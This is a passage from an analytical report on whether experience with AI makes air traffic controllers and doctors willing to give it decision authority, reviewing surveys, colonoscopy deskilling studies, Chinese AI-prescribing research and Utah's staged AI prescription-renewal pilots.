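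There is reason for some caution about the high acceptance of the Digital Executive. The question described the system as "teaming with you", which sounds less drastic than handing over the sector. The survey was also limited to people whose work involved AI or was affected by it, and EASA recruited partly through its own AI community. About three-quarters of respondents worked with AI directly. They may have liked AI before they worked with it, as with the doctors in the earlier example.

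Most respondents (78%) also reported more than ten years of professional experience. The published averages cover the whole group, so they don't show whether answers differed by length of experience, knowledge of AI, or job, such as controller, pilot or engineer. People from all over aviation were asked to imagine being a controller, and most of them had probably never been one.

The survey also asked who should be accountable if the Digital Executive let two aircraft get too close. Only 6% chose the human planner, while 39% chose the organisation that runs the air traffic service and 27% the authority that approved or oversaw the system. One respondent feared being blamed for the automation's mistakes. Pilots' unions also worry about people being held accountable for systems they don't control. *ATCO skills with the use of Artificial Intelligence and legal liability* (2025), from the international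 federation of controllers' associations (IFATCA), discusses the legal side.

### Years in the job and experience with tools

Recent research on controllers provides little evidence on whether experience makes them more willing to hand over authority. *Cleared for Takeoff* (Schon, Bruder and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 83 controllers online about whether they intended to use AI. Trust in the technology and emotions about it were significant predictors of intention, and the full statistical model explained 78.5% of the variation. Among pilots, trust in automation explained far less of the variation in acceptance of smaller crews.

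The two results are not directly comparable because the controllers' model combined several attitudes. Schon and colleagues also measured willingness to use AI, not how many controllers would let it issue instructions.

Cartocci, Veyrié and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control*, compared people with different amounts of experience. They tested 11 experts, mostly instructors, with an average of 15 years' experience, and 10 students about to start work at a control centre. Both groups used software that solved conflicts between aircraft, with and without a heat map to help explain its solutions. The explanations made both groups more willing to adopt the system. The students thought it affected their work more than the experts did.

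The study had only 21 participants, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference in how experts and students responded to explanations. The experts were also 19 years older on average, so any difference between the groups could be due to age. The study also compared people by years in the job, not by experience with AI.

The evidence on experience is limited. None of these studies measured time in the job separately from time with automated tools and also collected views on who should make the final decision, although the 1998 survey of Boeing pilots showed that the two kinds of experience can be distinguished.

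Observations of controllers at work show more clearly what they learn from using tools. For *Trust & Air Traffic Control* (2026), Procter and Rouncefield watched and interviewed controllers in two British operations rooms. Controllers learned from their own experience and from colleagues which unusual cases a tool handled badly. When in doubt, they compared it with other tools, and they were trained never to rely on tools alone. *Trustworthy AI* (2025), another British field study, similarly concludes that a tool need not be perfect as long as controllers can recognise when it is unreliable.

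This fits the idea that experience brings trust closer to the level a system deserves, rather than always raising or always lowering it. A veteran might rely on a conflict detector more than a trainee does in ordinary traffic, and less in situations where it is known to fail. If a survey asked each of them for a single trust rating, their answers could be the same. However, the researchers observed trust in tools that supply information, and controllers might find it harder to learn the weak points of an AI that makes the decisions itself.

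Procter and Rouncefield found that controllers used more shortcuts with experienced colleagues whose style they knew, and were more formal and cautious with newcomers. They trusted newcomers at first because of the training and checks that had qualified them for the job. An AI system might have to earn trust in a similar way, starting with formal approval and gaining more freedom after months of working with the same team.

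IFATCA's *The future of Air Traffic Management* disputes the common belief that controllers oppose all change, noting that they face changes nearly every week. In *User experiences and expectations towards automation and safety in air traffic control*, Svensson and Peukert note that controllers in earlier studies sometimes resisted automation. The paper also warns that high levels of automation can harm controllers' performance and make them less aware of the traffic, so some of that resistance may be justified. British controllers must currently handle traffic for at least 14 hours a month to remain qualified, which could be difficult if their main job were to monitor an automated system.

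## Doctors in the United States and Germany as AI use spread

Unlike pilots, many doctors can choose whether to use AI at work. Surveys can therefore compare users with non-users, but selection is again a problem because the two groups may already have differed before either used AI. Doctors have also adopted AI quickly enough for repeated surveys to show whether opinion in the profession changed as use grew.

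### Three surveys of American doctors

The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) compares the answers of 1,692 doctors in early 2026 with those of 1,183 in 2024 and 1,081 in 2023. The survey is a repeated cross-section, so it shows changes across the profession but not in individual doctors.

| Share of doctors | 2023 | 2024 | 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
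| Have at least one AI application in their practice | 38% | 48% | 72% |
| See an advantage for patient care | 65% | 69% | 76% |
| More excited than concerned about AI | 30% | 35% | 37% |

The 72% figure is based on the 1,342 doctors who answered that question. The AMA's headline figure of over 80% also counts the 9% who were unsure which AI tools their practice offered. Some of the 34-point rise, though hardly all of it, may come from changes to the survey. In 2026 the AMA added two applications to the list doctors chose from and included some partly completed questionnaires for the first time.

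Between 2024 and 2026, doctors' use of AI rose by 24 percentage points, while the share who were more excited than concerned rose by 2. If the surveys were random samples, the 95% confidence interval for the change in enthusiasm would run from a fall of about 2 points to a rise of about 6, so enthusiasm may not have grown at all.

Using AI could still have had a moderate effect on opinion that these figures don't show. If experience had made one in five of the new users more excited than concerned, and nothing else had changed, the overall share would have risen by about 5 points, which is within the interval. If it had changed the views of half of the new users in this way, the share would have risen by 12 points. The surveys would probably have detected that rise, unless bad news about AI was making opinion more negative at the same time.

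Among the doctors, 76% saw an advantage for their patients, while 37% felt more excited than concerned and another 40% were equally excited and concerned. The first question was whether AI tools help a doctor care for patients, and the second was how the doctor feels about AI's growing role in their work. A doctor who is glad to be rid of paperwork can answer yes to the first and still be uneasy about where the technology is heading.

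### What doctors use AI for, and what they ask for first

These doctors mostly use AI for paperwork and reading. The most common use in 2026 was summarising medical research and standards of care, reported by 39% of doctors, up from 13% in 2024. Next came drafting discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes (30%), documenting visits and billing codes (28%) and summarising patients' charts (28%).

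Only 17% of American doctors used AI to assist with diagnosis, up from 12% in 2024. They made up less than a quarter of the doctors who used AI, and the AI only advised them. A doctor who signs a note drafted by AI, or orders a test after reading its suggested diagnosis, still makes the decision. So although AI has spread rapidly in American medicine, few doctors have experience with AI that makes decisions itself.

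Summaries can still influence decisions. If an AI summary of a patient's chart leaves out an allergy, the doctor may prescribe the wrong drug without knowing there was anything to check. In the four-job model described earlier, these tools gather and analyze information but leave the choice of action to the doctor.

The AMA also asked doctors what would help them adopt AI tools, and 88% said it was important that a trusted organisation had validated a tool's safety and efficacy and kept monitoring it. Assurances about data privacy were important to 86%. Recommendations from colleagues mattered less. Doctors also ranked seven possible regulations by how much each would increase their trust in AI and their likelihood of adopting it. Clear rules on liability ranked highest on average, and 31% of doctors put them first. Most doctors also wanted a say in which tools their practice adopted, with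 55% wanting to be consulted and 30% wanting to be responsible for the decision.

This fits the prediction that accountability and perceived safety matter more than experience. The support is fairly weak, though, because it is easy to call something important in a survey, and a majority of doctors did so for 19 of the 21 factors listed. The AMA also asked about adopting tools rather than letting them decide.

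A smaller survey shows more directly how the stakes affect trust. In *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, 75% of 57 acute-care clinicians trusted AI for stable patients on a ward, but only 44% trusted it for critically ill patients in intensive care. The same people answered both questions, so differences in experience cannot explain the gap.

### How users differ from non-users

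*Health Care Professionals' Perceptions of AI in Clinical Practice* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared frequent and infrequent AI users among 2,235 staff at two large American academic health systems, about one in seven of whom were doctors. The odds of using AI daily rather than occasionally were 3.7 times as high among people who expected it to make their work more enjoyable as among those who expected no change. Of all respondents, 71% trusted human experts more than AI to give a diagnosis.

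Chen and colleagues conclude that greater exposure to AI increases optimism about it, but their data could also mean that optimistic people use AI more, and they call for research into whether attitudes drive use. Scepticism about AI in medicine evidently extends to younger staff. Respondents aged 29 or under were the least engaged. Three-quarters of them rarely used AI at work, and they were more negative about its effect on their jobs.

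Two German surveys looked more closely at experience. *Physicians’ Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* (Heinrichs, Kies and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 498 doctors between February 2021 and January 2022, before ChatGPT came out. About 61% were radiologists, whose speciality took up AI early, and 95% said they were interested in AI. The questionnaire presented AI mainly as a diagnostic tool, such as software that finds patterns in scans.

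Doctors who were more familiar with AI had fewer concerns about it (r = 0.39). This effect size compares the 39 doctors who called themselves "very familiar" with AI in medicine with the 35 who were "not at all familiar". It is not a correlation across all 498 doctors, and comparing the two extremes usually gives a larger figure than comparing doctors who differ by one level of familiarity.

In the ranks behind the figure, which run from the most concerned doctor to the least, the very familiar doctors were on average about 60% of the way along and the unfamiliar ones about 38%. That is a clear difference, but many unfamiliar doctors would still have fewer concerns than many familiar ones. The gap in enthusiasm was wider, at 66% against 34%.

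Neither age nor years of clinical experience was notably linked to doctors' concerns, but chief physicians had fewer concerns than residents, the doctors still in specialist training. The position itself may explain this difference. Chief physicians often have a say in which tools a department buys and may feel less threatened by them.

Heinrichs and colleagues write that concerns diminish with familiarity and professional use, but one of their own results counts against reading this as evidence that using AI reassured people. They divided doctors into those who used AI at work, those who did not but planned to, and those who had no such plans. The doctors who only planned to use it were the most enthusiastic. When doctors are ranked from least to most enthusiastic, the average position of this group is 61% of the way up the ranking, compared with 51% for actual users and 40% for those with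 no plans.

The planners had not used AI at work, so their enthusiasm cannot have come from that. Some may have tried it at home, but the simplest explanation is that enthusiastic doctors plan to use AI and later do. Using AI may also reduce doctors' initial enthusiasm, which would explain why users ranked below planners. A single survey cannot show this, since the users may have been different kinds of doctors to begin with. Radiologists, for example, may have had AI installed in their department whether they wanted it or not.

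Only 29 of these 498 doctors (5.8%) saw AI as a sole decision-maker, while 90% saw it as an aid for medical staff. Even if all 29 were among the 214 doctors who felt quite or very familiar with AI, 86% of that group did not see it as a sole decision-maker. Of the whole sample, 82% worried about liability, and 63% thought doctors should bear responsibility for wrong diagnoses involving AI.

The second survey, *Attitude and perception toward artificial intelligence among German physicians* (Giebel, Raszke and colleagues, 2026), analysed answers collected between August and October 2024 from 445 doctors with intensive-care experience. Of these, 102 (22.9%) had knowingly used AI at work. Others may have used it without knowing, because a monitor or scanner may contain AI.

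The doctors who had used AI were more favourable towards it than those who had not, by roughly 0.23 points on a five-point scale. This is a Cohen's d of about 0.32. Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individuals differ. A randomly chosen user would be more favourable than a randomly chosen non-user about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference. With groups of this size, the 95% confidence interval for d runs from about 0.1 to 0.55, so the true difference could be trivial or moderate.

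Years of intensive-care experience again made almost no difference. Giebel and colleagues are more cautious about cause than Heinrichs and colleagues, and say they cannot tell whether using AI improves attitudes or good attitudes lead to use. The second explanation is especially plausible in their sample, because 92% of the doctors were in leadership positions and many had probably influenced whether their department used AI.

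Only 8.3% of the 7,475 doctors contacted returned the questionnaire. If doctors interested in AI were more likely to reply, the sample as a whole would look too favourable to AI. The effect on the gap between users and non-users is harder to predict. For instance, non-users with no interest in AI may not have replied, which would make the gap look smaller than it is. The scale also measured attitudes to AI in general, with statements such as "I am afraid of AI", and did not cover who should make medical decisions.

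### The same clinicians before and after using AI

Surveys of the same people before and after they use a system avoid much of the selection problem. Their results differ in direction.

In the trial reported in *From Tool to Teammate*, clinicians worked through written cases with an AI tool. The share who said they were open to using AI to help with complex clinical reasoning rose from 91% beforehand to 99% afterwards, though it had little room to rise. The trial randomly assigned clinicians to see the AI's opinion either before or after forming their own. Because everyone used the AI, there was no comparison group to show whether openness would have changed without it.

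The clinicians may have liked the AI partly because it agreed with them, just as the air traffic controllers preferred advice that matched their own solutions. When the AI was shown the clinician's opinion first, its list contained all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses in 48% of a sample of cases, compared with 3% when it worked independently. About 96% of the clinicians said that seeing its recommendations made them more confident in their own. If they liked the AI partly for agreeing with them, their confidence would be a poor guide to whether they were right.

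Trust in AI fell among both radiographers, who take X-ray images, and student radiographers in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*. Both groups rated their trust from 0 to 5 before seeing any AI feedback and again after working through three examinations with it. The radiographers' average fell from 3.9 to 3.2 and the students' from 4.1 to 3.4.

Six of the 40 radiographers and 10 of the 54 students dropped out, but this cannot explain the whole fall in trust. Even if everyone who left had started with the maximum score of 5, the average among those who stayed would still have fallen by about half a point in both groups. Whether they were right to lose trust depends on how good the AI was.

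Another study, *Implementing an Artificial Intelligence Decision Support System in Radiology*, reports interviews with radiologists before and during the introduction of an AI system. At first they were guarded but willing, and one thought it would be "almost negligent not to look at it". They trusted it less once they were using it, citing false alarms and missed findings, and a trainee called it "too junior at the moment".

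In a wider review, *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, 28 of 57 studies reported higher trust, confidence or willingness to adopt AI. The other 29 did not necessarily find a decrease, since some may not have measured any of these. These mixed results fit the idea that experience moves trust towards the level a particular system deserves.

Most of these experiments were short. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* (Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues, 2026) covers a longer period, following the use of an AI adviser built into the patient records system at 16 private clinics in Kenya. Clinicians chose when to ask for its advice. The share of visits in which they asked rose from 4% to 47% over eight months in 2024, and those interviewed said their confidence in the tool had grown. The clinics also promoted the tool and shortened its answers after complaints,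 so confidence was not the only reason for the rise.

Clinicians in Kenya used the adviser mainly for difficult or unclear cases and often skipped it when a case looked familiar. Obong’o and colleagues warn that overconfident clinicians may therefore ask for help too rarely. Because the clinicians could ignore any recommendation, the study shows growing reliance on advice but does not show whether anyone would have let the AI treat a patient without a clinician.

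How often doctors overrule an AI is a better clue to how much authority they are willing to give it. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) examined this among radiologists using software in routine practice to look for blood clots in the lungs. They still disagreed with the software after years of use, and their agreement did not simply rise with their engagement. They accepted its result more readily when it found no clot than when it found one.

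Later scans were more likely to support the radiologists when they diagnosed a clot the software had not reported than when they dismissed one it had. Their behaviour also changed over time, but the researchers could not tell whether the radiologists were learning when to trust the software or developing automation bias. Heinrichs and colleagues interviewed a radiologist in Germany who had seen both automation bias and algorithm aversion, including co-workers who contradicted the AI on principle.

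### Whether doctors keep the skill to take over

Doctors, like air traffic controllers, need to keep their own skills to be able to override a machine. Budzyń and colleagues' 2025 study of colonoscopies in Poland suggests that routine use of AI may weaken these skills, even when the AI only gives advice. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The AI marks suspicious spots on the screen, and the doctor decides what to do.

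According to Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, four Polish centres introduced the AI in late 2021 and then performed some colonoscopies with it and some without. Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies performed without AI in the three months before its introduction with those performed without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors had been in practice for an average of 28 years and had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

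The doctors found at least one adenoma or cancer in 28.4% of patients before the AI arrived and in 22.4% afterwards, when working without it, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, reports that they found these growths in 145 of 648 patients in the second period. At the old rate, they would have found them in about 184.

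The study was observational, and the patients in the two periods may have differed in ways the researchers did not measure. But the second period included more men, who are more likely to have adenomas. That should have raised the detection rate, which makes the result more convincing. Zhou also points out that Budzyń and colleagues did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel. If doctors hurried on the days without AI, they could have missed growths without losing any skill. The average number of adenomas found per patient did not fall significantly, and the number of advanced adenomas hardly changed.

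In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, notes that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the AI came in, so tiredness or lack of time may also have lowered the detection rate. Osmani doubts that doctors with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests that they may have changed their habits instead. Either change would harm patients, but a doctor who has stopped searching carefully needs a reminder, while one who can no longer recognise an adenoma needs retraining.

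van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter responding to the study, offer a more favourable interpretation. When a tool reliably takes over part of a task, people practise that part less and turn their attention to others, which they call "skill reallocation". They consider this safe only if hospitals preserve the skills doctors need when the tool fails, for example by scheduling regular work with the AI switched off. In their reply, Budzyń and colleagues described their own study as a source of hypotheses rather than firm conclusions.

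A newer trial in Norway found no such decline. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They measured the share of patients in whom a doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
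| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's results after AI differed significantly from its results before. For the experienced doctors, the odds ratio was 0.93, with an interval from 0.76 to 1.12. The Polish estimate was 0.69 after adjustment for differences between patients, which is below that range, so a decline of that size seems unlikely among the Norwegian doctors. But the Polish estimate is uncertain, and the two studies counted different growths. Some of the less experienced doctors also performed very few colonoscopies in the last phase.

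The two studies also tested different situations. The Polish doctors worked without AI on some days while still using it on others, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it entirely. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may therefore disappear once doctors stop using AI. Even a temporary loss would matter if a hospital's system failed, because its doctors, like the Polish ones, would be working without AI soon after using it.

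A third study followed 53 doctors for three years. According to the *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), those who were already good at finding adenomas kept improving in colonoscopies without AI, while the weaker ones showed no significant change. Doctors may improve over three years through practice alone, which could hide some harm caused by the AI.

Many doctors worry about losing skills, though the share varies with the question. Scientific American reported in August 2026 that 77% of physicians in a survey of US health-care workers feared losing skills through over-reliance on AI. In the AMA survey, 28% were somewhat or very concerned about their own skills, while 70% were concerned about those of students and residents. Doctors can have this worry and still like the technology. Of 124 doctors using AI for colonoscopies in the US veterans' health system, nearly 78% liked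 it and a quarter worried about relying on it too much, according to AGA's *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*.

Doctors with less than 10 years in practice were more likely to worry about losing their own skills (35%) than those with more than 30 years (21%). Younger doctors have more working years ahead in which to depend on AI, and less experience working without it. They may also benefit most from it, since in the Norwegian trial only the less experienced doctors found significantly more polyps with its help.

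## Doctors in China and AI that prescribes drugs

Zhang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Receptiveness of physicians towards artificial intelligence-driven drug prescription*, surveyed 2,708 doctors in China about AI that chooses a drug and writes the prescription. Their survey came closer to asking who should decide on a treatment than the American and German surveys, which mostly asked doctors about AI in general or about software that helps with diagnosis.

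### The system the doctors had to imagine

Before answering, the doctors watched a 50-second video. Its script appears in the survey's protocol, published in *Factors Affecting the Receptiveness of Chinese Internists and Surgeons* (Shen, Gong and colleagues, 2025). In the video, AI uses a patient's data to prescribe a drug, and a doctor reviews the prescription, which goes ahead by default unless the doctor vetoes it. Zhang and colleagues later described a slightly different arrangement, in which the AI fills in the form and the doctor clicks "Submit" to send it, edits it first, or clicks "Void".

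Both are forms of conditional autonomy, but with the "Submit" button, the doctor makes the final decision. Some doctors who watched the video may have pictured a prescription that goes out unless they stop it. Either way, a doctor looks at every prescription, so the survey does not show how many doctors would let AI prescribe alone.

The survey ran from May to September 2025 in 76 hospitals across 14 provinces. To represent different kinds of doctor, the researchers used stratified sampling, recruiting separately from richer and poorer provinces and from each of China's three levels of hospital. Within these groups, they picked well-known large hospitals, which invited smaller partners, and hospital managers then invited the doctors, so the selection was not random. Three-quarters of the final sample worked in top-level hospitals, which handle about half of China's hospital admissions.

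Of the 3,493 doctors who took part, 271 did not finish. The researchers also removed 278 who finished in under three minutes and 236 whose answers failed basic checks. Some of these, for example, expected to be ready for AI prescribing before the first person at their hospital, which is impossible because they work there too. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the missing doctors were plausibly less enthusiastic about AI.

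The setting may also have encouraged positive answers. Researchers were in the room to explain the questions, and hospital managers knew who attended. The video mentioned that AI was part of China's next five-year plan and that AI prescribing might raise productivity. Participation was voluntary and unpaid, and the researchers anonymised the answers before analysing them, but doctors could easily have guessed which answers were welcome. Several of the researchers had developed a prescribing AI, and Shen and colleagues hoped the results would show how to "nudge" reluctant doctors.

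### Readiness and autonomy

Of the 2,708 doctors, 78% expected to be ready to use AI to prescribe a drug within five years. Even if none of the 785 doctors who dropped out or were removed had expected this, the share would be 61%.

Zhang and colleagues describe these doctors as receptive, but the doctors were answering a question about what they expected to happen. A doctor who dislikes the idea may still expect the hospital to require it by 2030. The question also did not specify a drug or a situation, so a doctor who would use AI for one kind of repeat prescription counts the same as one who would use it for nearly everything.

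Doctors also had to choose whether it mattered more to them that a medical AI system delivers what it promises or that it does not affect their autonomy. Sixty-six percent chose autonomy. Zhang and colleagues take this to mean that doctors prefer conditional autonomy to a fully autonomous AI.

That is a reasonable guess, but the question mentioned neither arrangement. Some of the doctors who chose autonomy might want AI only to give advice, or not to be involved at all. Some who chose effectiveness might also insist on a veto, and may have chosen effectiveness only because an AI that doesn't work is useless whoever has the final say. So the 66% could overestimate or underestimate support for conditional autonomy. A direct test would ask doctors whether they would accept each of three kinds of AI prescription, one that needs a doctor's approval, one that a doctor can veto and one that no doctor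 sees.

When asked where AI prescribing should start, 74% of the doctors chose standard treatment guidelines, 55% chose decisions on whether to continue a patient's current treatment, and 44% chose decisions that depend on many variables. Fewer chose situations in which relying on humans alone could cause a critical delay (24%) or staff shortages (11%). Fewer than 2% thought no setting was suitable.

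In the two most popular settings, a doctor can fairly easily check the AI's prescription by comparing it with a guideline or with what the patient already takes. When a decision depends on many variables, AI may be more useful, but its prescription is harder to check.

The Chinese doctors also ranked five features of a prescribing system, placing convenience and proven effectiveness well ahead of explanations, oversight and openness about how the system works. Liability was not one of the five. American doctors put clear rules on liability first when the AMA asked them about regulation, but this does not show that Chinese doctors care less about it.

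### Optimists and pragmatists

Zhang and colleagues then looked for different types of doctor. They measured how similar each pair of doctors' answers to 22 questions were. A computer program grouped the most similar doctors, then merged the groups until two remained. The researchers named the 1,358 doctors in one group "optimists" and the 1,350 in the other "pragmatists".

The researchers measured how similar two doctors were with a correlation, which compares the pattern of their answers but ignores how high the answers are overall. If one doctor rates three statements 5, 4 and 5, and another rates them 3, 2 and 3, they match perfectly, although the first is much more positive. The researchers chose this method because some people avoid the ends of any scale. As a result, the groups do not separate doctors who like AI from doctors who don't as simply as their names suggest.

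The table shows how the two groups answered some of the questions.

| Answer | Optimists | Pragmatists |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI will eventually improve the quality of healthcare | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI prescribing is useful where standard guidelines exist | 80.8% | 66.5% |
| Medical societies or hospitals could set standards without regulators | 38.9% | 23.6% |
| Strongly insist that AI explain its prescriptions | 12.6% | 21.5% |
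| Expect to be ready for AI prescribing within five years | 81.5% | 74.8% |

The gap in readiness, about 7 percentage points, is the smallest in the table, and three-quarters of the pragmatists expected to be ready. The program used readiness as one of the 22 answers to form the groups, which would tend to widen the gap.

Optimists were more likely than pragmatists to put an AI's effectiveness above their own autonomy (odds ratio 1.65). Combined with the overall result, this implies that roughly 40% of optimists and 29% of pragmatists did so, which means most optimists still put their autonomy first.

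The share of optimists is also uncertain. The researchers drew 1,000 new samples from the same 2,708 doctors, so that some doctors appeared several times in a sample and others not at all, and repeated the grouping each time. Optimists made up 50.1% of doctors in the main analysis but 64.5% on average in the new samples, with a standard deviation of 16.2 points. If each doctor had a fixed type, random sampling would produce a standard deviation of only about 1 point, so many doctors must have been grouped differently depending on who else was in the sample. Opinion may be closer to a continuum than to two separate camps.

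### Whether using AI made doctors optimistic

Zhang and colleagues found that a high level of experience with medical AI was the strongest predictor of being an optimist (odds ratio 2.98, 95% confidence interval 2.53 to 3.51). That corresponds to roughly 66% optimists among doctors with a high level of experience and 40% among the rest.

The link itself seems fairly solid. It was statistically significant in 98.9% of the new samples, although the odds ratio was lower on average (2.55) and varied a good deal (standard deviation 0.66). The published interval is too narrow because it treats the two groups as fixed.

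A bigger problem is how the researchers measured experience. They did not record how often or how long doctors had used AI. They counted doctors as highly experienced if those doctors agreed that they were good at using medical AI. The strongest answer also meant that a doctor was constantly learning new skills with it, which is close to a definition of enthusiasm. This overlap could help explain why experience predicts optimism.

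The odds ratio mostly compares confident users of medical AI with less confident ones, rather than doctors who had used it with those who had not. Of all respondents, 85% had some experience with medical AI, and at least three-quarters of the less experienced group must have used it.

Zhang and colleagues nevertheless conclude that differences in optimism are "caused by" differences in earlier exposure to medical AI. They base this on a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of one variable's effect passes through another. Men were 9.2 percentage points more likely than comparable women to be optimists, and they rated their experience with AI more highly. According to the analysis, about 27% of that gap in optimism, or 2.5 points, passed through experience.

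Mediation analysis can divide the effect this way only if experience comes before optimism and nothing unmeasured affects both. But doctors who are optimistic about AI have more reason to practise with it, and an interest in technology could lead to both experience and optimism. The survey was cross-sectional, so it could not establish which came first, and it did not measure interest in technology. Even if the assumptions hold, experience did not account for nearly three-quarters of the gap between men and women, so the analysis does not support the broader claim that exposure explains differences in optimism.

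If the researchers are right that experience turns pragmatists into optimists, however, raising a doctor from low to high experience would increase the chance of being an optimist from about 40% to 66%. Optimists and pragmatists differ by only 7 percentage points in readiness, so the chance that the doctor expects to be ready would rise by less than 2 points. The real effect could be larger, because experience might also affect readiness in ways that the two types do not capture. But an odds ratio of nearly 3 for optimism does not imply a large effect on willingness to use the system.

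Years of clinical practice, age and rank did not significantly predict which type a doctor was. Similarly, years of experience made little difference to doctors' attitudes in the German results. In China, however, senior doctors were usually also older and had practised for longer, and the analysis included all three variables at once. This makes their separate effects hard to estimate, so task experience could matter somewhat more than the results suggest.

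### A hospital where AI chose the dose

Some of the same researchers had already tested a prescribing AI on patients at their hospital in Tianjin. The patients were receiving transplants of blood-forming cells from donors who were not full genetic matches. The donor's immune cells can attack the patient's body, a complication called graft-versus-host disease. The drug ruxolitinib can help prevent it, but doctors have to judge who needs the drug before the disease appears.

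According to the trial's registration, *Prevention of Severe Acute Graft-versus-host Disease in Adult Patients* (Institute of Hematology & Blood Diseases Hospital), the AI predicted each patient's risk of severe disease. High-risk patients received 5 milligrams of ruxolitinib twice a day, moderate-risk patients received half that dose, and low-risk patients received only the usual preventive treatment. The AI therefore chose among three treatments that people had defined in advance, which is a much narrower task than prescribing in general.

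Chen and Gale (2026) report in *Physician-complementing artificial intelligence in haematology* that the AI monitored more than 140 changing clinical variables. Doctors could change or decline its prescriptions, but most doctors and patients agreed to let it prescribe. This is better evidence of willingness to delegate than a forecast about the next five years, because the doctors were treating real patients.

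The trial studied an unusual group. The doctors worked at the hospital that had developed the AI, and all 115 patients had to consent to join, so people who strongly disliked the idea could stay out. The trial also had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether doctors at other hospitals would have agreed as readily, or whether working with the AI made these doctors more willing to use it.

Chen and Gale argue that AI is most useful to skilled doctors in complicated cases, because people can consciously consider only a few things at once. In an earlier study of breast cancer treatment, specialists said they needed information on 15 variables to make a recommendation, but an analysis of their recommendations showed that they used only three or four. An AI could take all 15 into account.

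The same argument casts doubt on the doctor's veto, because a doctor who can consider four variables cannot fully check a prescription based on 140. Chen and Gale reply that complicated cases require skilled doctors who can evaluate the AI's recommendations. A skilled doctor may well notice that a dose is dangerous or that the AI has overlooked something about the patient, but it is less clear how the doctor could tell whether the AI has weighed the other variables correctly. The doctor may instead have to decide whether to trust the system as a whole, based on its results with earlier patients.

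### Authority in stages in Utah

Utah's pilot programs require that kind of record before giving AI more authority. In the acne program described by ASCO AI in Oncology, doctors stop approving each prescription after the first 100 patients and eventually check only a weekly sample. Patients pay from $4.99 a month, according to Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*.

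Doctronic's program for renewing prescriptions follows a similar sequence. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) says the AI must show consistent safety in each phase before the next begins. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a law firm's summary, says a doctor must check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug and about 10% of renewals after that. Counting each class separately makes sense because an AI that handles blood-pressure pills well may still make mistakes with blood thinners.

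Checking this many patients should reveal common mistakes but could easily miss rare ones. If an AI made a dangerous mistake with one patient in 1,000, doctors would have a 90% chance of seeing none among the first 100 patients and a 78% chance among 250. Even if they found no mistakes in 100 patients, the true rate could be as high as about 3%, using the usual 95% confidence level. Later sampling adds evidence, but if doctors check only 10% of renewals, they will miss about nine in ten rare mistakes and find the rest only after the prescription has gone out.

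Utah limits the harm from such mistakes partly by restricting what the AI may prescribe. Doctronic's AI can renew about 190 drugs, but it cannot start a new treatment, change an existing one or renew controlled substances. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a doctor to review a case.

After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy had received no reports of serious safety incidents, but it did not yet have robust evidence of benefits. Disagreements between the AI and its supervising doctors carried at most a "minor-to-moderate" risk. According to *Healthcare AI*, the State of Utah's slides for its medical board, doctors reviewing the renewals agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with one another, and the AI was generally too cautious. Agreement is only a rough measure of quality, since a reviewer who has already seen the AI's answer may be inclined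 to accept it. The state has begun an independent evaluation.

### Doctors object to AI refills

In an April letter, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the Doctronic program immediately. The board advises the state on regulating doctors, and 11 of its 14 members signed the letter. They argued that every refill requires a clinical decision, because someone has to check for side effects, adjust the dose and make sure the drug still works. Without these checks, a patient could spend months or years on an outdated treatment. They also objected that they had learned about the program only after it was live.

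The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce pointed out that a doctor was still approving every renewal, and that other medical professionals had reviewed the program before its launch. The doctor's approval addresses the worry about patients at the time, but the program is meant to reach a stage where doctors no longer approve each renewal, and the board's objection applies mainly to that stage.

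The two sides also disagree about what the AI should be compared with. The board compared it with a doctor who reassesses the patient at each refill. The state replied in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) that refills often receive much less attention. A doctor covering for a colleague may approve a queue of requests with little review, and pharmacists in most states can supply some emergency refills using only a record of what the patient has collected before. Many people, including about 22% of adults in Utah, have no regular doctor, so their alternative to the AI may be to go without the drug.

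The office concedes part of the board's case in its memorandum. A full medical history matters most for patients with long-term conditions, who are the patients the program serves. A blood-pressure drug that was safe last year may be unsafe now if the patient's kidneys have weakened, and a pharmacy record would not show the change. But the office decided not to require access to full medical records, because that would exclude many of the people the program is meant to help. It proposed that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or speak to a doctor, and ask those who decline why.

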